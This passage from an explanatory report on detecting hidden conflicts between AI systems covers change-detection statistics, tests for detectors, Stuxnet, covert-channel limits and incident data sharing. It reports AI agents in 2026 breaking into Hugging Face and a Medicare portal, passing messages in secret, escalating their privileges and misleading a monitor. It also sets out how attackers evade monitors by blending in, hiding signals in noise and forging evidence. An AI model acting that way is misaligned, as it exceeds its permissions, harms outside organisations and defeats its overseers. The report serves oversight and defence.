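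The formula somewhat overestimates these delays, because a threshold of ln(γ) usually makes false alarms rarer than required. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart*, from the statistical software maker JMP, gives calculated delays for a CUSUM detector with one false alarm per 465 readings. The detector takes 38 readings to detect a rise of half a standard deviation and 10.4 to detect a rise of one, while the formula gives 49 and 12. All of these are averages, and an individual delay can easily be half or twice as long.

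The delay also depends on how often readings arrive. Daily readings would miss the two-hour fights in Anthropic's sabotage experiment. With one reading a minute, 55 readings would take less than an hour, but one false alarm per 1,000 readings would mean a false alarm about every 17 hours. To keep the rate at one per 1,000 days, γ must be 1.44 million, which raises the delay to about 113 minutes. The detector would then detect a typical fight just as it ended, unless the fight moved the readings by much more than half a standard deviation, as it might well do on a small server.

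Frequent readings are also less independent than daily ones, because a busy minute usually follows another busy minute. Each reading therefore adds less information than the formula assumes, so an ordinary busy hour can push the total over the threshold. Xie and colleagues list this dependence, and conditions that keep changing after the event, among the main difficulties with modern data. CUSUM also needs a correct baseline, which would be hard to maintain for data like the Virginia data centre's power swings.

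Analysts also have to choose what size of change to look for, without knowing what size a hidden conflict would produce. But CUSUM has the advantage that, unlike with Bayesian detectors, they don't have to guess how often conflicts occur. Halme and Koivunen compared the two approaches in simulations where the average rose by half a standard deviation. The Bayesian detectors were faster for many of the times at which the change could occur, but CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay.

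### Watching many series at once

An observer would want to watch many series, but each one adds false alarms. If each of 100 independent series has one false alarm per 1,000 days, the observer will get one about every ten days. To bring the total back to one per 1,000 days, each series must have only one per 100,000 days. With this stricter limit, the formula's detection delay for a rise of half a standard deviation increases from 55 to 92 days.

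An observer who combines the series can do better. Li (2017), in *Efficient Global Monitoring Statistics for High-Dimensional Data*, simulated 100 independent series with one false alarm per 1,000 readings overall, and raised the average of some of them by half a standard deviation:

| Series that changed | Average delay in readings |
|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | About 64 |
| 3 of 100 | About 36 |
| 10 of 100 | About 17 |
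| All 100 | Under 3 |

With 1,000 series and only one of them changing, Li's method took about 82 readings to detect the change. That is 18 more than with 100 series, as the formula predicts. Monitoring more series delays detection surprisingly little, provided that they are independent.

The best way to combine the series depends on how many of them a conflict would disturb. A detector that adds up nearly all the evidence is fast when many series change, but it needed 110 readings to detect a change in only one, because noise from the other 99 obscured it. A detector that uses only the strongest evidence took about 63 readings in that case, but almost nine when every series changed. Li's method compares the whole spread of results with what chance would produce, and came close to the best alternative in most cases.

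The delay of under three readings is the least trustworthy, because most alarms that involve many series would come from common causes such as power cuts, holidays and faulty updates. A conflict between two AI systems on a few servers would more likely resemble the first row. Li assumes that analysts have already used a statistical model to remove any dependence between the series, which would be difficult for outages, traffic and prices together.

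An alarm for the whole group also doesn't show which series changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, study detectors that identify the changed series. They point out that any detector with a finite average time between false alarms will eventually raise an alarm even if no series ever changes. In that case, someone who waits for the first alarm and reports the series it identifies will report only false detections, even after a wait of 10,000 days.

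Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore divide the error rate by the expected length of monitoring and call the result error over patience. If an observer keeps this at 0.0001 a day and expects to monitor for no more than 500 days, the expected share of reported detections that are false is at most 5%, whatever rule the observer uses to decide when to stop. If the observer instead waits until five series have raised alarms, and no more than two series ever really change, at least three of the five alarms are false. Under the same limit, the average wait for such a report must be at least 6,000 days.

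The guarantee can hold for dependent series too, as long as the evidence for each series remains valid when the observer uses all the others to decide when to stop. But it covers only the claim that a series has changed, so an observer might correctly detect changes in five series and still be wrong about the cause.

### Testing a detector without a confirmed case

Developers have no confirmed cases of hidden conflict that affected the public, so they can't test a detector on one. They can still test parts of the detector in three ways.

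In the first method, developers replay past events by feeding the detector old telemetry in the order it arrived and counting the alarms. The October 2025 AWS outage, the loss of data centre load in Virginia in July 2026 and Addbot's mass removal of links on Wikipedia would be good tests. A detector that labels these events as conflicts isn't ready for use. The developers must finalise its settings beforehand and test it on events that they didn't use to design it. Axelsson questioned some promising early results for intrusion detectors because their developers had trained them on data very similar to the test data.

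Replaying ordinary outages measures a detector's false alarm rate, but it takes many outages to show that the rate is low. If a detector raises no false alarm in n ordinary outages, its developers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. The combination of three independent signs should wrongly flag one ordinary outage in 8,000. To confirm that rate directly, the developers would need about 24,000 outages without a false alarm, which is 24 years of data at 1,000 outages a year. In practice, they would have to rely on showing that the signs are independent.

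Replay does not test whether the detector would catch a real conflict. Some past outages may also have involved unrecognised conflicts. If the detector flagged one of these, the developers would count a correct alarm as a false alarm.

The second method is to inject simulated conflicts. The developers could set AI agents against one another on isolated machines, as Anthropic did, record the resulting traffic and errors, and add these to real telemetry from a normal week. They could then measure how many of the fights the detector finds, and how large a fight has to be for the detector to find it. The test is more convincing if the analysts don't know when a fight has been added. Physicists looking for gravitational waves have tested themselves by having a few colleagues secretly add a fake signal to the data.

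If the detector finds 18 of 20 injected fights, its true detection rate is probably between 68% and 99%. This wide range has only a small effect on the probability of conflict after one sign, which would be between about 1.4% and 1.9% in the invented case of 1,000 outages.

The greater uncertainty is whether real conflicts resemble the simulated ones. Injection tests the detector only against tactics that its developers thought of or that their agents used, and an AI system that knew about the detector might choose others. Simply adding recorded traffic to normal telemetry also leaves out how the rest of the network would react, such as customers' programs retrying their requests.

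The third method is to record forecasts and score them. After each flagged outage, before the cause is known, analysts write down a probability for each explanation. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An analyst who gives a faulty update a 70% probability scores 0.09 if the operator later confirms it and 0.49 if the operator rules it out. Lower scores are better, and scores from many outages show whether the analysts' probabilities are reliable.

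We would learn little for years from scoring analysts' estimates of the probability that an outage came from hidden conflict. If 2% of flagged outages came from conflicts, there would still be a 13% chance of finding none in the first 100, or about two years of flags. In that case, an analyst who always answered 0% would have a perfect score. Forecasts about what will happen next are more useful. An analyst who believes that two services are fighting can predict that the second will fail within an hour of the next burst of traffic from the first, then check whether that prediction is more accurate than one based on the second service's normal failure rate.

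A forecast can't be scored if nobody ever establishes the cause of the incident, and this would usually be the case for a successful hidden conflict. Scoring also depends on the official explanation being right. If investigators record a concealed attack as a software fault, an analyst who correctly suspected a conflict will get a worse score than one who suspected a fault.

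## How far AI systems could hide a conflict

How often investigators mistake one AI system's attack on another for an ordinary fault depends largely on how well the attacker could hide it.

### The case that nobody would notice

The attacker A. Nobody describes waits until it can destroy every copy of its rival at once. It might reach offline backups through hacked industrial robots or people it has paid or deceived. Afterwards it may corrupt research data to make the rival's failure look like a basic design flaw. It also reports unremarkable results to its own operators to hide how capable it has become.

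A single strike that destroyed the other system would defeat most of the tests described so far. The destroyed system couldn't reply, so there would be no two-sided pattern to find. CUSUM and similar methods detect lasting changes, but the strike would be a single event, similar to those caused by ordinary faults.

A much less capable attacker might also go unnoticed. Bollinger and colleagues argue that an agent only has to look normal to avoid detection. One specialist they interviewed expected an intruding agent to first find out which security tools were in use, then run only programs the organisation had already approved. Agents can also write new software for each attack, so investigators can't find the next attack by searching for software from the last one. Some agents may not need to hide, since people check an agent's work less carefully once it has proved useful.

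### The case that traces would remain

The opposing argument starts from the fact that an AI system runs on computers that someone owns, powers and pays for, and usually has to use a network to attack its rival. One person interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that a leading model needs at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and that some designs need 72 or more.

Spending is a weaker trace. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens (word fragments) a day for about $75. A hundred such agents would cost about $7,500 a day, which a large company could easily overlook on its cloud bill.

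The victim makes concealment harder. It may change its passwords while the attacker is still mapping its systems, or keep logs on a machine that the attacker never finds. An attacker can also leave a trace by shutting out other intruders. One interviewee expected a rogue agent to repair the weakness it had used to break in. The human-written malware Mirai and Hajime both closed entry points after breaking in, although Bollinger and colleagues write that this behavior has no direct analogue in human attacks.

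Staying hidden also slows an attacker down. Copying a rival's one-terabyte model to look for weaknesses takes a little over two hours at a billion bits a second. If the attacker copies it a thousand times more slowly to blend in with normal traffic, it takes about 93 days, and by then the rival may have replaced the model.

### Stuxnet

The best-documented attempt to pass off sabotage as ordinary breakage is Stuxnet, malware that most analysts believe the United States and Israel made. Its target was a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that often broke by themselves. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes two versions with quite different methods:

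| | Earlier version | 2009 version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Closed valves so that gas pressure built up inside the centrifuges | Sped the rotors up from 63,000 to 84,600 turns a minute for 15 minutes, then about a month later slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again |
| What the control room would have seen | A 21-second recording of normal readings, repeated throughout the attack | The last normal speed, if the screens showed speed at all |
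| How it spread | Someone had to install it or open an infected file | It copied itself through networks and USB drives |
| How it came to light | Researchers recognised it only after finding the later version | An antivirus company noticed it in 2010 |

The operators had little reason to suspect an attack. Their screens showed a grey dot for each centrifuge that the safety system had shut off, and grey dots were so common that they appear in official press photographs from 2008. Langner argues that the makers of the earlier version deliberately limited the damage. Letting the pressure keep rising would have made hundreds of centrifuges fail together, and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. Instead the attack put extra stress on the rotors so that they would wear out early and break later.

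Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used inspectors' reports to estimate the damage. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Officials told them that up to 10% could fail in a normal year, or about 217 in three months. If the 1,000 failed within three months, as the inspectors' reports suggest, the plant was losing centrifuges more than four times as fast as usual. Yet its output of enriched uranium rose over the same period, which helped to hide the loss. PBS (2011) gives an estimate of 2,000 broken centrifuges since 2007, so the suspicious failures were about half the total.

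Outsiders could see that something was wrong, but they couldn't establish the cause from the number of failures. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation, but they also considered badly made parts, and they couldn't confirm that the plant used the motor controllers the malware targeted. Experts could study the attacker's code, but they still disagreed about what damage it had done. By October 2011 Albright's organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), was stating as fact that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of its impact circumstantial and inconclusive.

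The earlier version of Stuxnet went unrecognised for at least three years. Someone submitted a copy to a virus-scanning website in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The 2009 version went undetected for about a year, until a Belarusian company, VirusBlokAda, found it. To reach more computers, its makers had added stolen security certificates and several ways into Windows that nobody else knew about, and these attracted attention, rather than the broken centrifuges. The 2009 version also contained the earlier attack, switched off, and Langner thinks that researchers might never have discovered that attack otherwise.

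Stuxnet supports parts of both arguments. Its makers hid sabotage for years in a plant where machines broke all the time. But they did so by limiting the damage, and the earlier version depended on such exact knowledge of the plant that a change in its layout could have made it useless. When they wanted to reach more machines, they gave up much of their concealment. The case doesn't show how often concealment succeeds, because an attack that stayed secret wouldn't be on record. Stuxnet was also a one-way attack, planned by people, against a victim that wasn't looking for it.

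### False evidence at the Winter Olympics

Attackers can also leave the damage visible but hide who caused it. On 9 February 2018, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. The official website and the stadium's Wi-Fi stopped working, and some visitors couldn't print their tickets.

Analysts soon found code that resembled the work of North Korean and Chinese hacking groups. The best clue was a list of the tools used to build the program, which Microsoft's programming tools add to finished programs. It exactly matched the list in a program from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Within a month, researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that the rest of the program was built with newer tools than those listed, so someone must have copied the list from a Lazarus program. In October 2020, American prosecutors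 charged officers of Russia's military intelligence agency with the attack.

The forgery failed because it contradicted another part of the same program. An AI system might check its forgeries more carefully, but they would also have to match records it can't see or change, such as a network operator's.

False evidence also makes genuine evidence less useful. Suppose a mark appears in 90% of one group's attacks and in 1% of everyone else's, a likelihood ratio of 90. If one in ten other attackers starts to copy the mark, the ratio falls to about 8. In Anthropic's sabotage experiment, some agents planted code that looked like another agent's work. A third system could do the same to make two others appear to be fighting.

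### How much can hide in noise

Stuxnet's makers hid extra breakages among ordinary ones. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) works out how much radio communication can be hidden in noise in a similar way. In the paper, Alice sends a faint signal to Bob while a watcher, Willie, tries to tell whether he is hearing her signal or only noise.

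They proved a square-root law. If Alice has n chances to send a signal, the amount of information she can safely get to Bob grows only with √n. If she tries to send more, then as n grows, either Willie detects her or Bob can't read the message reliably.

To measure Willie's success, they add the probability that he raises a false alarm to the probability that he misses a real message. If he ignores the signal and guesses, the sum is 1. Alice wants to keep it at 1 − ε or higher, where ε is small. If her signal has power P and the noise has power σ², she succeeds when:

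(P / 2σ²) × √(n/2) ≤ ε

Willie can average over more readings as n grows, so Alice has to make her signal weaker. If ε is 0.1 and n is 10,000, her signal can have at most about 0.28% of the noise's power. If n is a million, the limit is about 0.028%. She then has a hundred times as many chances to send but must use a tenth of the power each time, so she can send only about ten times as much.

*Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (2019) proves a similar limit for extra packets hidden in network traffic, if the ordinary packets arrive at random and the watcher knows their average rate. Someone could hide roughly a thousand packets among a million, or roughly ten thousand among a hundred million.

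How many centrifuges a saboteur could break unnoticed depends on how well the engineers know the normal failure rate. If they knew that about 870 broke at random in an average year, the saboteur could break about 30 more without standing out, because the number would typically vary by that much anyway. Over four years, the total the saboteur could hide would only double, to about 60. But if the engineers knew only that between 8% and 10% of the centrifuges normally failed each year, the saboteur could break up to 174 extra every year, and collecting more years of data wouldn't expose it. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) describes the same effect in radio, where a sender can transmit covertly at a steady rate indefinitely if the listener is unsure how strong the noise is. A reliable baseline may therefore help detection more than years of extra observation.

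The square-root law is a good guide to slow preparation and slow sabotage, which add small disturbances to noisy measurements. Staying within the law's limit would be harder in a two-sided fight, because neither side controls how much disturbance the other causes.

The law is a poor guide to a single devastating strike. It limits how much Alice can send but not how much harm a message can do, and a command that deletes every backup may be only a few dozen characters long. Everyone can see the damage afterwards, and the attacker relies on people misunderstanding its cause.

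Other assumptions may not hold in a conflict. Alice and Bob normally need to share a secret beforehand. Copies of one AI system could do this, but an attacker and its victim would not. According to *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), they don't need the secret if Bob receives a clearer signal than Willie. The law also fails for some channels, such as messages hidden in the timing of queued packets. It also assumes that Willie only listens, but a real operator can pause a program or move a server and see what happens.

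### Agents that cooperate in secret

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) applies similar mathematics to AI agents from different organisations that secretly cooperate, for example by agreeing which supplier will win each auction. A monitor can see the agents' messages, timing and tool use, but can't see inside their models. The secret message may be only a few bits long. An agent could send one bit by choosing whether to begin a review with a strength or a weakness, and either opening could be truthful.

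Ghanem proposes a detector that combines five kinds of evidence, including unusual wording, timing and links between what agents write and who wins. The planned experiment would test it against agents that keep changing their code to avoid detection. There are no experimental results yet, and Ghanem labels all the numbers in the results tables as placeholders, including a near-perfect score against known codes.

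The paper does prove a limit on detection. Let ε now stand for the relative entropy between normal and colluding behaviour, a measure of how different they look statistically. For any detector:

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + √(ε/2)

If ε is 0.005, the last term is 0.05. Any detector that wrongly flags 1% of innocent groups can then catch at most 6% of colluding ones. If the monitor sees only a quarter of the messages, the last term falls by half.

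Ghanem concludes that detection must fail when the rate of secret communication is below a certain threshold. Ghanem also writes that giving agents more tools lowers this threshold and so makes fewer cases detectable, but a lower threshold would make more cases detectable. If tools give agents more places to hide messages, they should raise the threshold.

A fixed threshold also conflicts with the square-root law, which implies that a monitor with an exact model of normal behaviour will eventually detect hidden communication at any steady rate. If ε is 0.005 for each round and the rounds are independent, the total reaches 0.5 after 100 rounds, and the most a monitor could catch rises from 6% to 51%. The threshold must therefore depend on how long the monitor watches and how accurate its model of normal behaviour is. Ghanem suggests combining evidence from several sessions, because agents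 could otherwise escape detection by spreading a message across them.

Agents in a conflict would usually have more to hide than colluding agents, because they have to do damage. A monitor that read only their messages might still miss the damage, so it would also need the victim's error logs.

### Doubts among security practitioners

Some of the people Bollinger and colleagues interviewed doubted that this kind of monitoring would work even against careless agents. A security engineer described years of attempts to flag abnormal server and browser behaviour automatically: "we never really succeeded at that." In the engineer's experience, hand-written lists of known attack patterns had worked better.

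An AI safety researcher replied that looking for departures from normal behaviour is the best available way to find new threats, but conceded that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend in. Both points may be right. Nobody can list the patterns of a completely new attack, but recorded conflicts between automated systems already provide some patterns to look for, such as programs that stop running at regular intervals or devices that suddenly close the same few ports. It makes sense to search for those first and treat other anomalies as reasons to look more closely.

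A software engineer called the project's attempt to tell agents' activity from people's "futile". Agents increasingly use the same devices, browsers and accounts as people. The engineer would instead monitor agents as if they were human and check only whether their output was harmful. Three other specialists were more hopeful that overly thorough work would reveal an agent.

The engineer's objection is a smaller problem for the search for hidden conflict than it may seem, because investigators can leave the question of whether each side was an AI until last. By then, they may have grounds to ask for private records. At present, though, those records may not help. One specialist said that security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI, because it makes no difference to stopping the attack.

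### When silence counts as evidence

A. Nobody considers whether people would notice too many AI projects collapsing, and answers that a superintelligent attacker would predict this and "ensure its methods remain undetectable". No observation could then count against the argument, because mysterious failures would be taken as signs of a war and the absence of such failures as a sign that the attacker is hiding it.

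If a sign would be evidence of a hidden war, its absence is evidence against one. Suppose a hidden war would produce a certain sign in 30% of years, and ordinary causes produce it in 5% of peaceful years. A year with the sign has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of war. A year without it has a ratio of 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, which is slight evidence against war. If the years are independent, ten years in a row without the sign reduce the odds of war by a factor of about 20.

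If the attacker hides perfectly, mysterious failures occur in 5% of years whether or not there is a war, so neither their presence nor their absence is evidence either way. Their absence would be evidence for a war only if they were rarer in war than in peace, perhaps because the winner also repaired ordinary faults. In that case, a mysterious failure would be evidence against a war.

A perfectly hidden war remains possible, but no observation could reveal it, so it is only worth testing for conflicts in which attackers make mistakes. If AI systems improve gradually, clumsy attempts should come before perfect ones. One person interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues expected the first rogue AIs to act strangely rather than like flawless strategists. A long period without failed attacks would therefore be some evidence against successful ones, unless capabilities had jumped suddenly.

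Several other observations should lower belief in a hidden war:

- Competing AI projects fail no more often than similar computing projects without rivals.
- Investigators who study unexplained failures closely find ordinary causes and intact backups.
- Developers and cloud companies check the logs from randomly chosen days and find no attacks between AI systems.
- Decoys that look like poorly protected AI systems attract only the usual criminals and researchers.
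- Several developers' most capable systems run side by side for years.

The last of these would be the most direct evidence against A. Nobody's prediction of a single winner. A. Nobody could reply that the surviving systems weren't yet true AGIs, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on what qualifies.

An absence of signs is stronger evidence against a conflict if someone has checked where the signs would appear. A year without unusual public outage reports is almost no evidence against a conflict inside one data centre. A year of clean log checks there would be much stronger evidence, especially if the operator kept the logs on separate machines that the AI systems couldn't alter. If a server normally records every login and an hour of records is missing, investigators should look for an explanation, though a full disk is a more likely cause than an attacker.

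## Sharing the data and deciding when to raise an alarm

Logs only help if the people reading them recognise what they show. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and it took weeks for people to recognise what had happened. Each company had records of part of the intrusion, and neither understood the whole until they compared them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI but reported only defensive measures, so this was not a war between AI systems. It is still the best-documented test so far of how quickly people recognise covert activity by AI systems.

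### From the first alert to the explanation

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in an internal software store in May. Around 26 May, one of the company's teams noticed an agent using this message board and getting some forbidden internet access, but both activities continued.

On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep, which is a check for open entry points on a network. Responders correctly traced it to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop, though the agents had taken administrator control of the store the day before.

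Their activity then overloaded the store, which stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and some added software that could run commands, both signs of an intruder with administrator control. They cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt store running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. Tests resumed on 7 July.

The leaders of the incident response missed the cooperation between agents. They didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although the responders of 27 June had seen it. The rebuilding fixed one weakness but didn't change the agents' behaviour. By the end of 8 July, the agents had set up another message board and reached the internet again.

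They broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. The company's reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. Some of these actions were preparations on other companies' systems.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real security alerts from everyday noise, and a combination of signals revealed a break-in. The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", so the company probably noticed within about five days. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse the attacker's log in hours rather than days. Commercial models refused the work because the log was full of real attack commands, so the company ran an openly available model,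 GLM-5.2, on its own machines. It advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

At that point, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not which model they used or who had started them. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.)

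At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the store. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys, and took control of more of OpenAI's own systems.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left with an outside storage service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found one of OpenAI's host names and the same storage account in its investigation. OpenAI announced the connection the next day, 24 days after the port-sweep alert. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the company still planned to publish more of its account.

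OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, as did much of the break-in at Hugging Face. Three alerts are too few to prove that staffing was the problem, but Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day.

### Two incidents that came to light later

On 30 July, Anthropic announced three break-ins by its models. They were found in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model read, wrote and did during a test. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's staff found a set that the search had missed. These transcripts recorded a fourth break-in, which happened in January.

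Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven test runs, so the first scan flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for each of those runs.

A search like this could still miss a conflict between AI systems. Two agents competing for a server inside one data centre might never use the internet, so the first scan might not flag them. Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either. Anthropic tested a new monitor on the transcripts of three of the incidents, and the monitor missed the most worrying one because it accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. Investigators should therefore compare what a model writes with what other machines recorded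 it doing.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct a break-in at an Australian government website. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the break-in through its own review and had recorded it by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

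That was 84 days after the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI said it had spent the last month of the delay "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and it attracted hoaxes, so nobody dealt with the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), which mistakenly dates the break-in to July, reports that officials still weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. An inquiry will examine why Australia's security agencies didn't notice the break-in themselves.

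The first official account of the agent's other activity was also incomplete. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister said three more websites might have been involved, but his deputy said the activity there appeared "entirely normal" and had reached only public information. According to Information Age's later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

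The table measures each delay from the first signal to the correct reading.

| First signal | First reading | Correct reading | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's port-sweep alert, 27 June | Test agents were misusing a shared store, and the test could continue | The agents had administrator control of the store | 8 days |
| Failure of OpenAI's store, 4 July | An intruder had compromised a server, which needed rebuilding | Agents in separate tests were cooperating and would try again | About 16 days |
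| Hugging Face's combined alerts, week of 13 July | AI agents of unknown origin had attacked | The agents came from OpenAI's tests | Up to a week |
| OpenAI's account alert, 19 July | Agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI | The same series of events included the attack on Hugging Face | 1 day |
| Anthropic's first search, July | Three incidents, closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models | Four incidents, in which models acted recklessly and misread evidence in their own favour | More than a month |
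| OpenAI's record of the Medicare breach, by 12 August | Services Australia saw a possible software weakness | An AI agent had broken in | At least 41 days |

The quickest correct interpretation came when two companies compared records. One case can't establish a rule, but comparing records would matter even more in a conflict between two companies' systems, because each company would see only its own side.

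### Who should hold the data

The simplest arrangement would be a central store where analysts could search every company's logs together. They would find matches quickly, but the store would also contain customers' private conversations, trade secrets and working passwords. Bollinger and colleagues warn that even a more modest monitoring body would attract spies, and perhaps AI systems looking for gaps in the monitoring.

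If companies share none of their data, the evidence is safer but may go unread. Anthropic held the transcript of its January break-in for about seven months before anyone recognised it, and no outsider could have known to ask for it.

Operators would probably do better to keep their full logs on machines that their AI systems can't alter, and send a shared body only short summaries of suspicious events. When two summaries matched, the body would put the companies in touch, and independent investigators could then read the full records. Anthropic has agreed to something similar by giving METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. But it did so voluntarily, and in a dispute between rivals at least one company might refuse access.

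*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) argues that the team that tunes agents for performance shouldn't control the thresholds for detecting misconduct. The paper studies secret cooperation between agents rather than conflict, but the same reasoning applies to setting the sensitivity of a conflict alarm, because that team loses working time whenever an alarm stops its agents.

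### What operators should share

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection with two credentials, a host name and a storage account. They didn't need to exchange transcripts. A useful summary of a suspicious event could be almost as short:

- the time of each suspicious action, to the second
- the addresses, accounts and credentials involved
- what happened, such as the deletion of files or loss of permissions
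- which ordinary causes the operator has ruled out
- how to reach someone who can stop the system at any hour

Companies will be reluctant to send one another live credentials, but they can compare hashes. A hash is a fixed-length code calculated from a piece of text, and the same text always produces the same code. Two companies that exchange hashes of long random credentials learn which ones they have in common and nothing about the rest. Hashing protects host names less well, because anyone can hash likely names and look for a match.

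If the two companies had compared such lists on 17 July, and Hugging Face had already found the host name, they might have made the connection three days sooner. OpenAI could then have stopped its tests before the agents read the 956 secrets.

The Medicare breach shows why the list should include the contact details. OpenAI had already worked out what its agent had done, but its warning arrived among hoaxes.

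### Bodies that could watch from outside

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already runs a Loss of Control Observatory. According to Bollinger and colleagues, it collects conversations with AI systems that users have posted online, and has documented hundreds of incidents of worrying behaviour by these systems. The observatory doesn't need any company's permission to collect these posts. A user might well post a log in which an agent reports that another program keeps deleting its files.

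But people post what they find odd, and some posts are fakes or publicity. An agent working on a server overnight may have no user watching it, and transcripts of companies' internal tests rarely become public.

Bollinger and colleagues propose a much larger international body to monitor AI systems that escape human control. It would be federated, with governments, universities, charities and individual analysts contributing evidence. It would issue warnings but leave regulation and emergency response to others. Government AI safety institutes, some of which already test companies' models before release, would help it obtain private evidence. The proposal is partly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which studies public information alongside its nuclear inspections.

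Such a body would probably have missed the port sweep and the outage, which took place inside OpenAI. It might have found the public datasets on Hugging Face where the agents left commands and stolen data, but only if an analyst had known what to look for.

Bollinger and colleagues estimate that the body would cost about $50 million over its first two to three years, or $17 million to $25 million a year. That is hard to justify for hidden conflict alone, since nobody has confirmed a case that affected the public, but easier if the body also records ordinary AI incidents, as they intend. They want charitable foundations to pay for most of it so that it doesn't depend on AI companies, but they acknowledge that foundations aren't accountable to voters and can lose interest.

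Deciding how much to keep secret is harder. If the body publishes exactly what it looks for, an AI system could learn to avoid it. If it publishes nothing, outside analysts can't contribute and nobody can check its work. Bollinger and colleagues propose publishing the general method and restricting the detailed signatures to trusted specialists. The public would then have to take the body's alarms on trust, unless independent testers ran replay and injection tests on its detectors and published the results.

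The body's tools could also do harm. Software that links an agent's accounts can link a dissident's accounts too, and a company could use shared logs to study a competitor. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might learn to file false reports against rivals. This could be the easiest attack in a conflict, because an AI system wouldn't need to break into anything if an accusation were enough to get a rival's system suspended.

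Finally, the body would have no legal power to demand records. Bollinger and colleagues think that cloud companies are unlikely to share theirs voluntarily and that only regulation would change this.

### What companies already have to report

Bollinger and colleagues want compulsory reporting of AI incidents, like the reporting required in aviation and nuclear safety. Some reporting duties already exist, but they mostly apply after serious harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury.

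The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines serious incidents by their consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Neither law would clearly have required OpenAI to report the port sweep or the outage. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, and a similar system for AI would have covered both events.

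A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee prompt reporting. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. The agency reported 117 of these (71%) at least 50 days after learning of them.

OpenAI's own reporting framework, published in September 2026, puts incidents that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. This gives a victim time to fix a weakness before others learn of it, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim. Private warnings and public reports need separate deadlines, perhaps a day for warnings and a few weeks for reports.

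Suspected conflicts between systems in different countries would be even more dangerous. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. If an American and a Chinese system seemed to be fighting, officials could use the channel to ask whether the other government knew about it. A denial would be weak evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would probably deny it too. An offer to pause the system at an agreed time would be more informative, since both sides could see whether the attacks stopped.

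### Warning levels

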